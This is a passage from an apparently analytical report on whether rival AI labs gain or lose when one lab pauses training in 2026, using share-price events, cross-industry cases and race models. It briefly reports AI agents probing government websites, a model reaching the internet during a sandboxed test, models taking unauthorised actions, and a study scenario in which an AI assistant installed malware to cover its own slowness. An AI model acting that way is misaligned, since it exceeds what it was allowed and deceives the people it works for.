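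The split between sectors is more convincing than any single share price. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026), communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, closed up 2.79% while technology closed down 1.67%, a gap of about 4.5 percentage points. Since Alphabet and Meta dominate their sector, its closing figure suggests their morning gains lasted.

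Roytburg reports two explanations for the rise. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, thought the big technology companies would save money. If AI keeps improving quickly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google must keep building data centres to meet demand. If progress slows, they can stop building and profit from what they already have. Luria compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which sharply increased its cash flow.

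Dan Ives, another technology analyst, thought that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta, software companies and other developers could use the time to catch up. This is the usual competitive effect, whereas the saving Luria describes would arise even if no rival gained ground.

The two explanations imply different movements in other shares. Ives's doesn't explain why chipmakers fell by 5% or 6%, since companies trying to catch up would still need chips. Luria's does, because the money Google saves on data centres is revenue its suppliers lose. If investors had expected laggards to catch up, the Chinese labs should also have gained, but they fell.

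Luria also expected Amazon to benefit, though, and its stock was down 1.6% that morning. Perhaps investors thought its business of renting computing power to AI labs would suffer more than its own spending would shrink. But Microsoft rents out computing power too, and its stock rose.

The gains of Intuit, Autodesk and Adobe suggest a third explanation. Their shares had fallen earlier because investors feared that AI products would replace their software, and slower AI progress would ease that threat. Analysts at the Chinese broker Zheshang Securities, whom 吕 cites, likewise expected a slowdown to hurt hardware makers and AI labs at first, and to help companies that build applications. Microsoft also sells a great deal of ordinary software, so the same effect may explain some of its rise.

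The pattern fits lower spending better than catching up. But it is weak evidence about a unilateral pause, because Amodei and Altman were proposing a coordinated slowdown. If every leading lab slows together, none gains lead time, and their suppliers lose business from all of them. If one lab pauses alone, its competitors still have reason to keep buying chips.

Investors also had good reason to doubt that a slowdown would happen. Luria pointed out that no lab had announced a halt to training, and thought that either every lab would slow down or none would. President Donald Trump played down the need for controls and worried about losing ground to China. Prices on 14 September therefore reflect the effect of a slowdown multiplied by its probability. If the weekend's news raised that probability by 10 percentage points, and this caused all of Nvidia's 2.5% abnormal loss, an actual slowdown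 would cost Nvidia's shareholders about 25%.

SoftBank's fall of 10.7% is large even for SoftBank, but it had at least two other causes. In an interview published that Saturday, Altman had said OpenAI would probably not list until the following year. A report of such a delay had already driven SoftBank's shares down in June. *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) also describes a new loan that SoftBank had taken out to invest in OpenAI. The loan was larger than the $10 billion SoftBank had sought, and debt magnifies shareholders' losses.

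The delayed listing has some connection to safety, since Altman said, according to 吕, that going public would be unwise in the current safety situation. But a later listing can hurt SoftBank, which needs cash, without reducing the value of OpenAI's business. SoftBank had fallen almost as much in April, when the bad news was about users and revenue, so the size of its fall doesn't show what worried investors.

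Other news was bad for shares in general. Brent crude oil approached $110 a barrel that morning, the yield on 10-year American government bonds briefly reached 5%, and traders saw an 88% chance that the central bank would raise interest rates that week. But this news can't easily explain why Alphabet rose while chipmakers fell.

### Zhipu in June and September

Zhipu's shares fell 10% on 14 September, the day after the company announced a large share sale. It offered new shares at HK$714 each, about 10% below the last closing price of HK$793. Few investors will pay much more than HK$714 when they can buy at that price, so the share sale alone could explain the whole drop, without any contagion.

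MiniMax provides better evidence, because 吕 reports no share sale by the company that weekend. Its shares fell more than 6%, which suggests that investors did not expect Chinese labs to profit from an American slowdown, but this is only one company on one morning. MiniMax was spending about 2.5 times its revenue on research and had raised money in July, so Zhipu's announcement may have reminded investors that MiniMax would need more money.

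Three months earlier, on 15 June, Zhipu's shares had moved the other way, rising more than 40% before easing to a 37% gain a few minutes after the Hong Kong market opened, according to 钛媒体's *大模型港股走强，智谱一度涨超40%*. The Chinese technology outlet linked the rise to reports that the American government had restricted exports of Anthropic's two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

If those reports were right, this was closer to a forced stop for one firm than to a voluntary pause, and foreign customers who lost access to Claude would have needed another supplier. Rivals should gain most in that situation. 钛媒体 only cites other media's reports of the restrictions, so this case needs more caution than the events that OpenAI and Anthropic announced themselves.

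Zhipu also opened its latest model, GLM-5.2, to all subscribers of its coding service, apparently to take advantage of the restrictions. MiniMax should have benefited from the same shortage of American models but was up only 2%, so most of Zhipu's rise was probably specific to Zhipu. Part of that may still be a competitive gain, since a company with a strong coding model ready to sell is better placed to win Anthropic's customers. A price taken five minutes after opening could also have changed a good deal by the end of the day.

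### OpenAI's second stop

OpenAI stopped training again from 20 September to 1 October, according to its later account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Investors learned of the stop days after it began. On Saturday 26 September, Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the decision had come hours after a disclosure on Friday. The relevant trading day is therefore Monday 28 September, eight days after the stop began.

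On that day the S&P 500 fell 0.77% and the Nasdaq 0.92%, according to the Austrian news agency APA's report *US-Börsen mit klaren Verlusten zum Wochenstart* (2026). Shares in the chip companies Micron, Intel, Qualcomm and Arm fell by up to 8.7%. APA cites OpenAI's stop as one reason for the poor sentiment around technology shares. No market report had done so in July or August.

*Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI* (Dittman, 2026) gives the war and AI equal weight in its headline, but the article puts rising oil prices and bond yields first. Hopes of an agreement between the United States and Iran had faded, and Brent crude cost almost $106 a barrel.

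Individual companies had news as well. Nvidia rose 1.7%, although it is the chipmaker that a pause in training would be most likely to hurt. A report that China might let its companies buy Nvidia's newest chips had helped, as had a larger share buyback programme. Meta, which one might expect to gain from a rival's pause, lost nearly 5% after a jury found that it had misled users about privacy. APA gives no figures for SoftBank, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Alphabet or Amazon, so it is unclear how OpenAI's pause affected them.

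Even with perfect data from that Monday, no one could separate the effect of the incidents from the effect of the pause, because investors learned about both over the same weekend. Condon connects the pause with OpenAI's review of cases in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. APA connects it with a model that reached the internet during a test in which it should have had no access. OpenAI called that incident less serious than some earlier ones, but it was the first since the company had tightened its safeguards.

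They may also have expected another pause, because OpenAI had already stopped once and its chief executive had endorsed a slowdown two weeks before. Trump had just told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", which made industry-wide rules less likely. A second voluntary pause therefore contained less new information than the first.

### What rivals did while the labs paused

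Rivals kept working. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released a new model, V4.1 Flash, on 10 September, according to another headline beside 吕's report. Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, had said in July that the company was putting a great deal of computing power into Gemini 4. Zhipu raised about HK$39 billion (roughly $5 billion) from a share sale and an accompanying bond, and planned to spend about 60% of it on its next generation of models, including the computing power to train them.

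Google's spending and Zhipu's fundraising don't look like responses to the pauses. Google takes far longer than a few days to plan spending on that scale, and Zhipu had already raised about HK$31 billion in July. Zhipu's new money will matter for the competition with American labs, but the company would probably have raised it without the pauses.

The available revenue figures also cover periods that ended in June, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so they can't show how it affected rivals. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter and made its first adjusted operating profit, according to market reports that 吕 cites. Zhipu's revenue in the first half of the year was about five times what it had been a year earlier, and MiniMax's was nearly four times.

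Anthropic was winning customers from OpenAI well before either lab paused. Tom's Hardware reported in April that OpenAI had lost market share to Claude, especially among programmers and companies. If Anthropic's revenue rose again in the autumn, a comparison of the two labs before and after August would count growth that was already under way as an effect of the pause. A fairer test would be whether customers left OpenAI faster after August than before, though Anthropic's own pause in the same months would complicate that too.

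OpenAI's restraint may also have helped Anthropic raise money. OpenAI put off its listing, while Anthropic went ahead with one it had planned before the September call for a slowdown. Money from public investors can pay for a lot of computing power. But Amodei had started that call, so Anthropic's listing is hardly an example of a rival ignoring safety to exploit a competitor's pause.

### What the new listings make measurable

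SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, and Anthropic followed on 19 November. Researchers can therefore observe share prices for two direct competitors of OpenAI, though the two prices are not equally informative about AI.

SpaceX's shares fell 2% on 14 September, which is small enough to be chance. The shares only partly reflect xAI's prospects, because SpaceX earns much of its money from rockets and satellite internet. The slowdown would help xAI catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic only if xAI didn't slow too, and Musk himself had supported the slowdown, so investors may not have expected xAI to gain.

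Anthropic's shares are much better suited to this purpose. If OpenAI has another incident, the change in Anthropic's share price should show whether investors expect Anthropic to win OpenAI's customers or to share the damage. If OpenAI then announces a pause a few days later, the further change in price would measure the effect of the pause, as long as investors had not already expected it. If Anthropic itself has an incident or pauses, researchers can measure its loss directly for the first time.

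The market model requires a history of daily returns, and by 4 December Anthropic had traded for only 11 days. It won't have as long a history as Jindal and Slotegraaf used in their bankruptcy study until about November 2027. Researchers could use a shorter period or just subtract the market's return from the stock's, but a forecast based on a few weeks of trading in a newly listed company will have large errors.

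SoftBank's shares fell as much as 16.58% on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's listing, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off Puts Focus on $64.6 Billion OpenAI* (2026). They were down 15% on 25 November, and Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Tumble to Lowest in Over a Year* (2026) gives Anthropic's "wobbly listing" as one of the reasons. But the Japanese chip companies Kioxia and Tokyo Electron were each down 14% that day, so SoftBank's fall was mostly part of a wider rout. Morningstar adds that OpenAI's valuation responds more to long-term trends in technology shares than to their daily movements, which is another reason not to use SoftBank's daily share price as a measure of OpenAI's value.

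There are also few events to study. An event study of the labs in 2026 could use about five dates, those in the table at the start of this section, and only three or four of them concern an incident or pause at a single lab. Suppose Alphabet's unexplained stock movement is 1.5% a day. The standard error of the average over four events is then 0.75%, so the average gain would have to be about 1.5% to be statistically significant. If Alphabet is worth $4 trillion, that is $60 billion per event, more than it could plausibly gain from a competitor's two-week pause.

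The study of AI failures by Song and colleagues did not measure competitors, so it doesn't fill the gap. Researchers could detect much smaller effects in Anthropic's shares than in Alphabet's, because a competitor's pause matters far more to Anthropic's total value. If Anthropic were valued at $1 trillion, a gain of $20 billion would be 2% of its value, compared with 0.5% of Alphabet's. With daily noise of 4%, which would not be unusual for a new technology share, researchers would still need about 16 such events to tell that gain from chance.

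## What decides whether rivals gain or suffer

Anthropic's shares have too short a history to show how a lab's pause affects its competitors, so the best guide for now is evidence from other industries. The table groups the cases by who stopped and on whose orders. The last column rates the evidence for whether rivals gained or suffered, which is usually better established than the size of the effect.

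| Case | Stop | Rivals' share prices | Likely reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German reactor closures, 2011 | Forced, almost half the reactors | Nuclear companies down, renewable firms up | Closures left a gap in supply | Fairly strong |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Forced, all deepwater drillers in the Gulf | Offshore drillers down | Fear of new rules, then a ban that left nobody to take the work | Moderate |
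| Boeing, 2019 and 2024 | Forced, one model | Airbus up | Blame fell on Boeing | Weak to moderate |
| Export limits on Claude, June 2026 | Forced, one firm | Zhipu up, MiniMax barely | Foreign customers needed another supplier | Weak |
| Toyota, 2010 | Close to forced | No usable measure; several rivals sold more | Buyers had many alternatives | Weak |
| Cruise, 2023 | Forced in California, then voluntary elsewhere | No usable measure | Waymo is a tiny part of Alphabet | Very weak |
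| Uber, 2018 | Voluntary, then forced | Nvidia down when it paused too | Doubts about the technology | Weak |
| Tylenol, 1982 | Voluntary | Down around new packaging rules, not the poisonings | Rules covered every drug company | Moderate |
| Toy recalls, 2007 | Mostly voluntary | Unclear, but sales fell | Nearly all makers used Chinese factories | Moderate for sales |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, August and September 2026 | Voluntary | No clear change | Products stayed on sale | Very weak |
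| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No general stop | Down, most for nuclear utilities | Same technology and regulator | Fairly strong |
| Bhopal, 1984 | No general stop | Down | Similar plants, proposed rules | Moderate |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | None | Up | Petrol prices rose | Moderate |
| Air crashes | Usually none | Near zero on average | Some passengers switched, others flew less | Moderate |
| Volkswagen, 2015 | None studied | Not measured; other German makers sold less | Shared national reputation | Moderate for sales |
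| Data breaches | None | Down in most studies, up in some | Attackers use the same methods on many firms | Weak |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | None | Up | The company's own error | Moderate |
| Call for an AI slowdown, September 2026 | Only proposed | Alphabet and Meta up, MiniMax down | Less spending on data centres | Weak |

Rivals gained when a government stopped one firm, in the cases where share prices are informative, and lost when the order covered them too. No voluntary stop in the table produced a clear rise in rivals' shares, but there are only four, and the effect can't be measured cleanly in any of them.

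The S&P 500 fell 0.7% on the day OpenAI announced its August pause, but Business Standard's *Wall Street Retreats as AI Stocks Slip and Treasury Yields Remain Elevated* (2026) also mentions Meta's court battles and cautious forecasts from the payments company Klarna. AI shares had swung all summer on worries that they had become too expensive, according to Seattle DJC's *Sinking AI stocks pull Wall Street further from record* (2026).

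Five conditions might explain why rivals gained in some cases and lost in others: who gets the blame, how easily customers can switch, whether rivals have spare capacity, how likely new rules are, and whether rivals can show that they are safer. Eighteen cases are too few to measure how much each condition matters, especially since the conditions often occur together. For example, nuclear utilities in 1979 shared a technology and a regulator, and their customers couldn't switch. Comparing firms affected by the same event is more informative than comparing whole industries.

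### Blame and the psychology of spillover

Rivals lost after most accidents that cast doubt on equipment or methods they also used, such as reactors, chemical plants and offshore wells. They gained when the failure looked like one company's poor work, as at Boeing and CrowdStrike. This distinction fits the cases in the table better than any other condition, but it's easy to decide that a fault was "shared" after seeing rivals' shares fall. For example, SentinelOne's software ran in the core of Windows, as CrowdStrike's did, and that would have seemed the obvious reason if SentinelOne's shares had fallen.

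The toy recalls are a fairer test, because the same shoppers were reacting in the same year. Rivals sold fewer toys that looked like the recalled ones and more that looked different.

Psychologists explain such differences by accessibility, which is how readily one company brings another to mind, and diagnosticity, which is how far people take the first company's failure as evidence about the second. Damage spreads when both are high. *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?* (Roehm and Tybout, 2006) reports three experiments on when a scandal lowers people's opinion of a whole product category and of competing brands. *Rival Brands' Response Strategies to Mitigate the Negative Spillover Effects* (Arway, 2019), a student thesis that builds on this work, gives the example of contaminated beef at McDonald's. The news hurts other fast-food chains if it brings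 them to mind and people think their beef might be contaminated too. A scandal about McDonald's taxes would bring the same chains to mind but wouldn't give people a reason to avoid their food.

Whether rivals suffer may depend on the size of the company that fails. Washington State University's *Food safety crises at smaller restaurant chains can hurt giants* describes an experiment in which an outbreak at a leading fast-food chain made people reluctant to visit its direct competitor, but had little effect on lesser-known chains. An outbreak at a lesser-known chain put people off the leading chains as well. Online complaints about cars, by contrast, spread more strongly from dominant brands to weaker ones. The restaurant experiment measured only what people said they would do, so it's too early to conclude that a small company's accident is more dangerous for an industry than a large one's.

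AI companies may be unusually exposed to one another's failures. Wang and Laufer (2025), in *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*, argue that people expect human workers to differ from one another but AI systems to be much alike. Their own examples are news stories, which can't test the claim, but 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues support it. The experiments had more than 3,000 participants and were mostly about mistakes in government welfare programmes. An AI's mistake lowered people's opinion of other AIs more than a person's mistake lowered their opinion of other people.

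*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested deliberate wrongdoing. Participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, that installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. In the first experiment, with 720 people, participants thought worse of the group the assistant belonged to, either chatbot assistants or human assistants, and the two effects did not differ significantly. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and the questions were about AIs or humans in general. The AI's misconduct still lowered opinions of AIs, but the human's no longer affected opinions of humans.

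These results show that distrust spreads, but they don't show that sales fall. Someone who thinks worse of every AI may still need one for work, and may choose one from the company with the better record.

### Switching and spare capacity

Rivals can't win customers who are unable to leave, but easy switching doesn't guarantee a gain. Shoppers could easily have switched from Target to other stores, but investors still sold those stores' shares. CrowdStrike's customers needed months to change products, yet SentinelOne's shares rose immediately.

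Switching explains more within a single industry, as Bosch and colleagues found for airlines with overlapping routes. Cheng and McDonald found opposite results for airlines and railroads, which they took as evidence that market structure matters and as a reason to doubt that contagion is the general rule.

Customers can leave very quickly when one company is blamed and similar products are available. In 2017, New York taxi drivers went on strike over President Trump's travel ban, and Uber announced that it had turned off surge pricing at JFK airport. Arway recounts that many customers thought Uber was undermining the strike, deleted its app and moved to its rival Lyft. They were angry about Uber's conduct, which gave them no reason to distrust Lyft's cars.

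Rivals may also have to spend money to win the customers they gain. Cleeren, Dekimpe and Helsen (2006) note that buyers may shift to competing products during a recall and competitors often spend more on advertising afterwards. In 2010, General Motors offered Toyota owners $1,000 to switch, so the discounts would have offset part of its gain in sales.

Spare capacity seems to have more effect on how rivals gain than on whether they gain. Tylenol's competitors could sell more painkillers within days, while Airbus's shares rose although it could build few extra aircraft. Airbus's gain did not show up in its deliveries, and anyone judging by its shares alone would have overestimated how many customers had moved.

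### New rules and proof of safety

Regulators responded to the Tylenol poisonings and the Deepwater Horizon explosion weeks after they happened, so researchers could measure the harm that the response did to other companies separately from the effect of the incident itself. The effect on rivals also depends on which firms a rule covers, as Germany's reactor closures showed.

Firms that appear safer usually lose less than other firms, but they don't necessarily gain. This was true of retailers with better information technology after the Target breach, and of offshore drillers that had disclosed more about their environmental record before the BP spill.

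Experts disagree about whether a rival should point out how it differs from the company in trouble. Wang and Laufer advise doing so, and backing it up with technical documents or outside endorsements. The American Marketing Association (2017), drawing on Borah and Tellis's research on car recalls, advises similar companies to avoid comparisons as soon as a rival has a recall. Both could be right, because saying nothing leaves any existing suspicion in place, but a denial may give the idea to customers who didn't already suspect the company.

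In the same research, a carmaker linked to a rival's fault loses $3.8 million a month in sales when concerns about the rival's model rise by 1%, according to the association. That rate can't hold for large increases. If it did, a doubling of concerns would cost the carmaker $380 million a month, more than the $300 million brought in by a model that sells 10,000 cars a month at $30,000 each.

### A formula for the net effect

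A rival's gain or loss in sales is the difference between what it wins from the paused firm and what it loses with the rest of the industry:

change in sales = *D* − (*S* × *f*) − *R*

*D* is the sales that move from the paused firm to the rival, *S* is the rival's normal sales, *f* is the fraction by which industry-wide demand falls, and *R* is the sales the rival loses because of new rules.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paused lab loses $5 billion of sales in a year. A rival that normally sells $60 billion a year picks up $1.5 billion of this, and the rest goes to other companies or isn't spent on AI at all. Before counting the effect of any new rules, the rival breaks even if the fall in industry demand, *f*, is 2.5%, because 2.5% of $60 billion is $1.5 billion. A smaller fall leaves the rival with a net gain.

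| Fall in industry demand | Rival's change in sales, no new rules | With rules that cost it $0.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +$1.5 billion | +$1.2 billion |
| 1% | +$0.9 billion | +$0.6 billion |
| 2.5% | 0 | −$0.3 billion |
| 4% | −$0.9 billion | −$1.2 billion |

The break-even point is low because the rival's existing sales are much larger than the new sales it could win. If the same $1.5 billion went to a rival that normally sold $10 billion, demand would have to fall by 15% to cancel the gain, assuming the smaller company could serve that many new customers.

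Dividing the formula by *S* gives the percentage change in the rival's sales:

percentage change = *D*/*S* − *f* − *R*/*S*

Without new rules, this resembles the straight line that Bosch and colleagues fitted to airline shares. But the psychological research suggests that *f* differs between rivals, because people are more suspicious of companies that resemble the one that failed.

The formula also leaves out how long each effect lasts. A rival might gain $0.9 billion during a pause and then lose $0.3 billion a year to rules that follow it, which would erase the gain after three years. The formula doesn't count researchers the rival might hire from the paused lab, or a lead it might gain in developing the next model.

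### What this implies for frontier labs

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, can both lose and gain from being similar to a paused rival. Their models use broadly similar methods, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had models that took unauthorised actions in the summer of 2026, so a customer could reasonably treat one lab's incident as evidence about the others. But similar models are also good substitutes. Someone who uses a chatbot can open another one in a minute, and a programmer can often change the model behind a piece of software without rewriting much of it. Large companies are likely to switch more slowly because of contracts and security checks. In the formula, a close competitor of the paused lab therefore has both a larger *D* and a larger *f*. Customers were already moving from OpenAI to Claude in the spring, so *D* can be large, but there is no comparable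 evidence on how much an incident reduces demand for AI in general.

When a lab pauses training, *D* is small at first because the lab's existing products stay on sale. Suppose a lab sells $1 billion a week and a pause delays its next model by two weeks. If 5% of its sales move to one rival during those two weeks, the rival gains $100 million. For a rival that sells $60 billion a year, a fall in demand of less than 0.2% over the year would cancel that gain. The incident can damage trust in every lab as soon as people hear about it. This suggests that rivals lose slightly in the short run, unless the pause lasts long enough for customers to notice that the lab's models have fallen behind.

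Scarce computing capacity would limit how many customers a rival could take, since every answer uses computing power. A rival with no chips to spare could raise its prices or restrict how much people use its models. It could also move chips from training to serving customers, but it would then lose some of the lead time it had gained from the pause. The paused lab's training chips, meanwhile, are free for other work. OpenAI shifted some of its resources to safety in August, according to Heath. A paused lab could also use its free chips to make its existing products faster or cheaper and so keep more of its customers.

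New industry-wide rules looked unlikely in the United States that autumn, which removed one of the main reasons for rivals' shares to fall after an incident. The effect of any new rules would depend on which labs they covered. Rules for American labs alone could help Chinese ones, much as Germany's closures helped Austrian power companies.

A rival lab would have difficulty proving that it is safer. Wang and Laufer praise how Anthropic distinguished Claude from ChatGPT with a training method based on written principles, which Anthropic described as more transparent. But using that method doesn't show that Anthropic's models cause fewer incidents. Customers would need results from the same tests on both companies' models, preferably run by outsiders, and one of Anthropic's own incidents happened during such an outside test. Wang and Laufer also warn that people come to associate companies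 that advertise the same values with each other. A lab that sells itself on safety may win customers after a competitor's accident, but it may also suffer more when another lab known for safety has one.

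## What the evidence means for a lab deciding whether to pause alone

Evidence from other industries suggests that few customers would switch to rivals if a lab briefly paused training. But many people who oppose pausing alone worry less about losing customers than about who will build the most powerful AI first.

### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a scenario in which one lab pauses to add safety measures while others keep training and releasing models without strong protections. Anthropic predicts that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public. It added that this had not happened yet.

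In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) applies the same reasoning to countries. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wants the industry to slow down, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

OpenAI also argues that a lab holding back alone can fall behind, and that its own pause hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future*. In the post, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

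The argument against pausing alone holds only if the lab loses its lead by pausing and the lab that overtakes it is less careful. If Anthropic falls behind a competitor with equally good safeguards, its shareholders lose money but the public is no worse off. The argument is therefore strongest against a long pause in a close race with a reckless rival.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models this worry mathematically. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

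Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The larger *μ* is, the more the race depends on skill and the less a team can gain by cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all *n* teams choose the same *s*. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

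*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

With *μ* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capabilities | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

More competitors and more enmity make disaster more likely here and, more surprisingly, so does knowledge of rivals' capabilities. When every team has that knowledge, the leader takes just enough risk to stop the second team from trying to overtake it. If the second team is close behind, the leader takes very few precautions.

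Armstrong and colleagues did not work out what happens if one team alone chooses complete safety, but we can calculate it from their assumptions. Take two teams with *e* = 1, each at *s* = 0.5. If one moves to complete safety (*s* = 1) and the other doesn't react, the careful team's chance of winning drops from 50% to 12.5%, while the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 44%. This supports the case against pausing alone, because the careful team gives up most of its chance of winning and the world becomes only slightly safer.

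But once the other team knows that its competitor has slowed down, it can take more precautions and still probably win. Its best choice is now about *s* = 0.82, which lowers the chance of disaster to about 12%. Even the careful team does better than before, because it wins a third of the time with an AI that always works, whereas previously it won half the time with an AI that worked half the time.

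This result depends on the rival understanding and fearing the danger. A rival convinced its own AI is safe would use the time to get further ahead. One lab's restraint also matters less when there are many rivals, because the others still have to race each other.

The model has one winner and one decision, and it leaves out customers, regulators and small accidents that might serve as a warning. Real labs release new AI systems every few months and can change their minds. A two-week pause slows a lab only slightly and is far from a move to complete safety.

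### What the labs have promised

Anthropic once promised to pause alone. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's first policy committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

That promise always had exceptions. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that the original 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, the company could also lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

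Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the explanation it published with the new policy, Anthropic (2026) cited competition but also said that governments had been slow to act and that one company might be unable to build some of the strongest protections. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

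Anthropic had also found it hard to tell when a model crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time the studies ended. It would still be hard to tell when a model crossed a threshold even if every competitor agreed to pause at the same one.

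Anthropic's new commitments depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead in building highly capable models, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its leading competitors can make such a case, it will match or exceed their protections, even if that requires a delay. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless lab, the situation that worries opponents of pausing alone.

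Anthropic had given up its promise to pause, but in April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate (Anthropic, 2026), and it paused that summer. A promise would still have been useful to competitors, who could have planned around it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its requirements for a type of risk if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

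The clause concerns safeguards, but it could also affect pauses, because the framework requires safeguards during the development of any model with "critical" capabilities. Lowering that requirement could let OpenAI restart sooner. This version of the framework dates from April 2025, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was replacing it.

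Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks considered competitors' models in some way. They doubt that this is safe, and point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. A lab can't easily see how capable a competitor's model is or how well the competitor protects it. Some harms also grow with the number of users, even if a similar model is already available. And one careless company could lead several others to loosen their safeguards at once.

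### The case for pausing alone

A serious accident could harm a lab far more than a few weeks of delay would, and it could harm other labs too. After Three Mile Island and Bhopal, investors marked down the shares of companies in the same industries that had done nothing wrong. A lab that pauses to fix a fault mainly protects itself, but its competitors also benefit.

A short pause should also reduce a lab's lead only slightly. If a lab is three months ahead of its nearest competitor and stops completely for two weeks, it is still about two and a half months ahead. The loss is smaller if research and smaller training runs continue, as they did at OpenAI in August. Williams and colleagues add that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, and can give a company more influence over future rules.

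Those benefits are harder to gain when the public judges all AI labs together. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) models how a group gets a bad reputation and why it may keep it. In each period, every member deals with a new partner, who decides how far to trust that member. The partner has only patchy information about the member's past, so the partner also considers the group's record. Some members are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who behave well only if a good record benefits them.

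An opportunist who has already cheated has less reason to stop, because the next partner may find out about the past anyway. A temporary rise in cheating therefore leaves many members with bad records who go on cheating. Partners then trust everyone in the group less, even honest newcomers, so newcomers gain little from honesty and some of them cheat too. The group's bad reputation can last long after the original cause has gone.

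Tirole's model fits AI labs only partly. Because there are few labs and their worst incidents make the news, customers can tell them apart better than the partners in his model can. But customers can't see how a lab trains and tests its models, so they have some reason to judge it by what they know of AI labs in general. If Tirole's reasoning applies, a lab gains the most from being careful while the public still trusts the industry. A lab that waits until after a run of accidents may get no credit for pausing.

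### Two labs and two payoff tables

Suppose, with invented numbers, that labs A and B each have a 10% chance of a serious accident if they continue and none if they pause. An accident costs the lab that has it $20 billion, so continuing has an expected cost of $2 billion. Pausing costs $1 billion in delays. If only one lab pauses, it also loses $3 billion of business to the other.

| Rivals gain from a pause ($ billion) | B continues | B pauses |
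|---|---|---|
| A continues | A −2, B −2 | A +1, B −4 |
| A pauses | A −4, B +1 | A −1, B −1 |

Lab A does better by continuing, whether or not Lab B pauses. If B continues, A loses 2 by continuing but 4 by pausing, and if B pauses, A gains 1 by continuing but loses 1 by pausing. The same is true for B, so both continue and lose 2 each, although each would lose only 1 if both paused.

Now suppose that an accident at either lab costs each of them $20 billion, because the public loses trust in AI or the government restricts it. Suppose also that customers don't switch labs when one pauses.

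| Labs share the harm of an accident ($ billion) | B continues | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| A continues | A −4, B −4 | A −2, B −3 |
| A pauses | A −3, B −2 | A −1, B −1 |

Pausing is now better for each lab whatever the other does, because customers stay where they are. If the $3 billion still moved to B, A would lose 6 by pausing alone and only 4 by continuing. Sharing the harm gives A no additional reason to pause, because the extra harm A prevents would have fallen on B.

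Labs that share a harm can have too little reason to prevent it. Nuclear and chemical companies faced the same problem before they began to police each other. If customers don't switch labs but a pause costs $3 billion instead of $1 billion, both labs continue and lose $4 billion each, because a lab that pauses alone loses $5 billion. If both paused, each would lose only $3 billion.

For a lab that cares only about its own money, pausing alone pays when

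*p* × *H* > *k* + *T*

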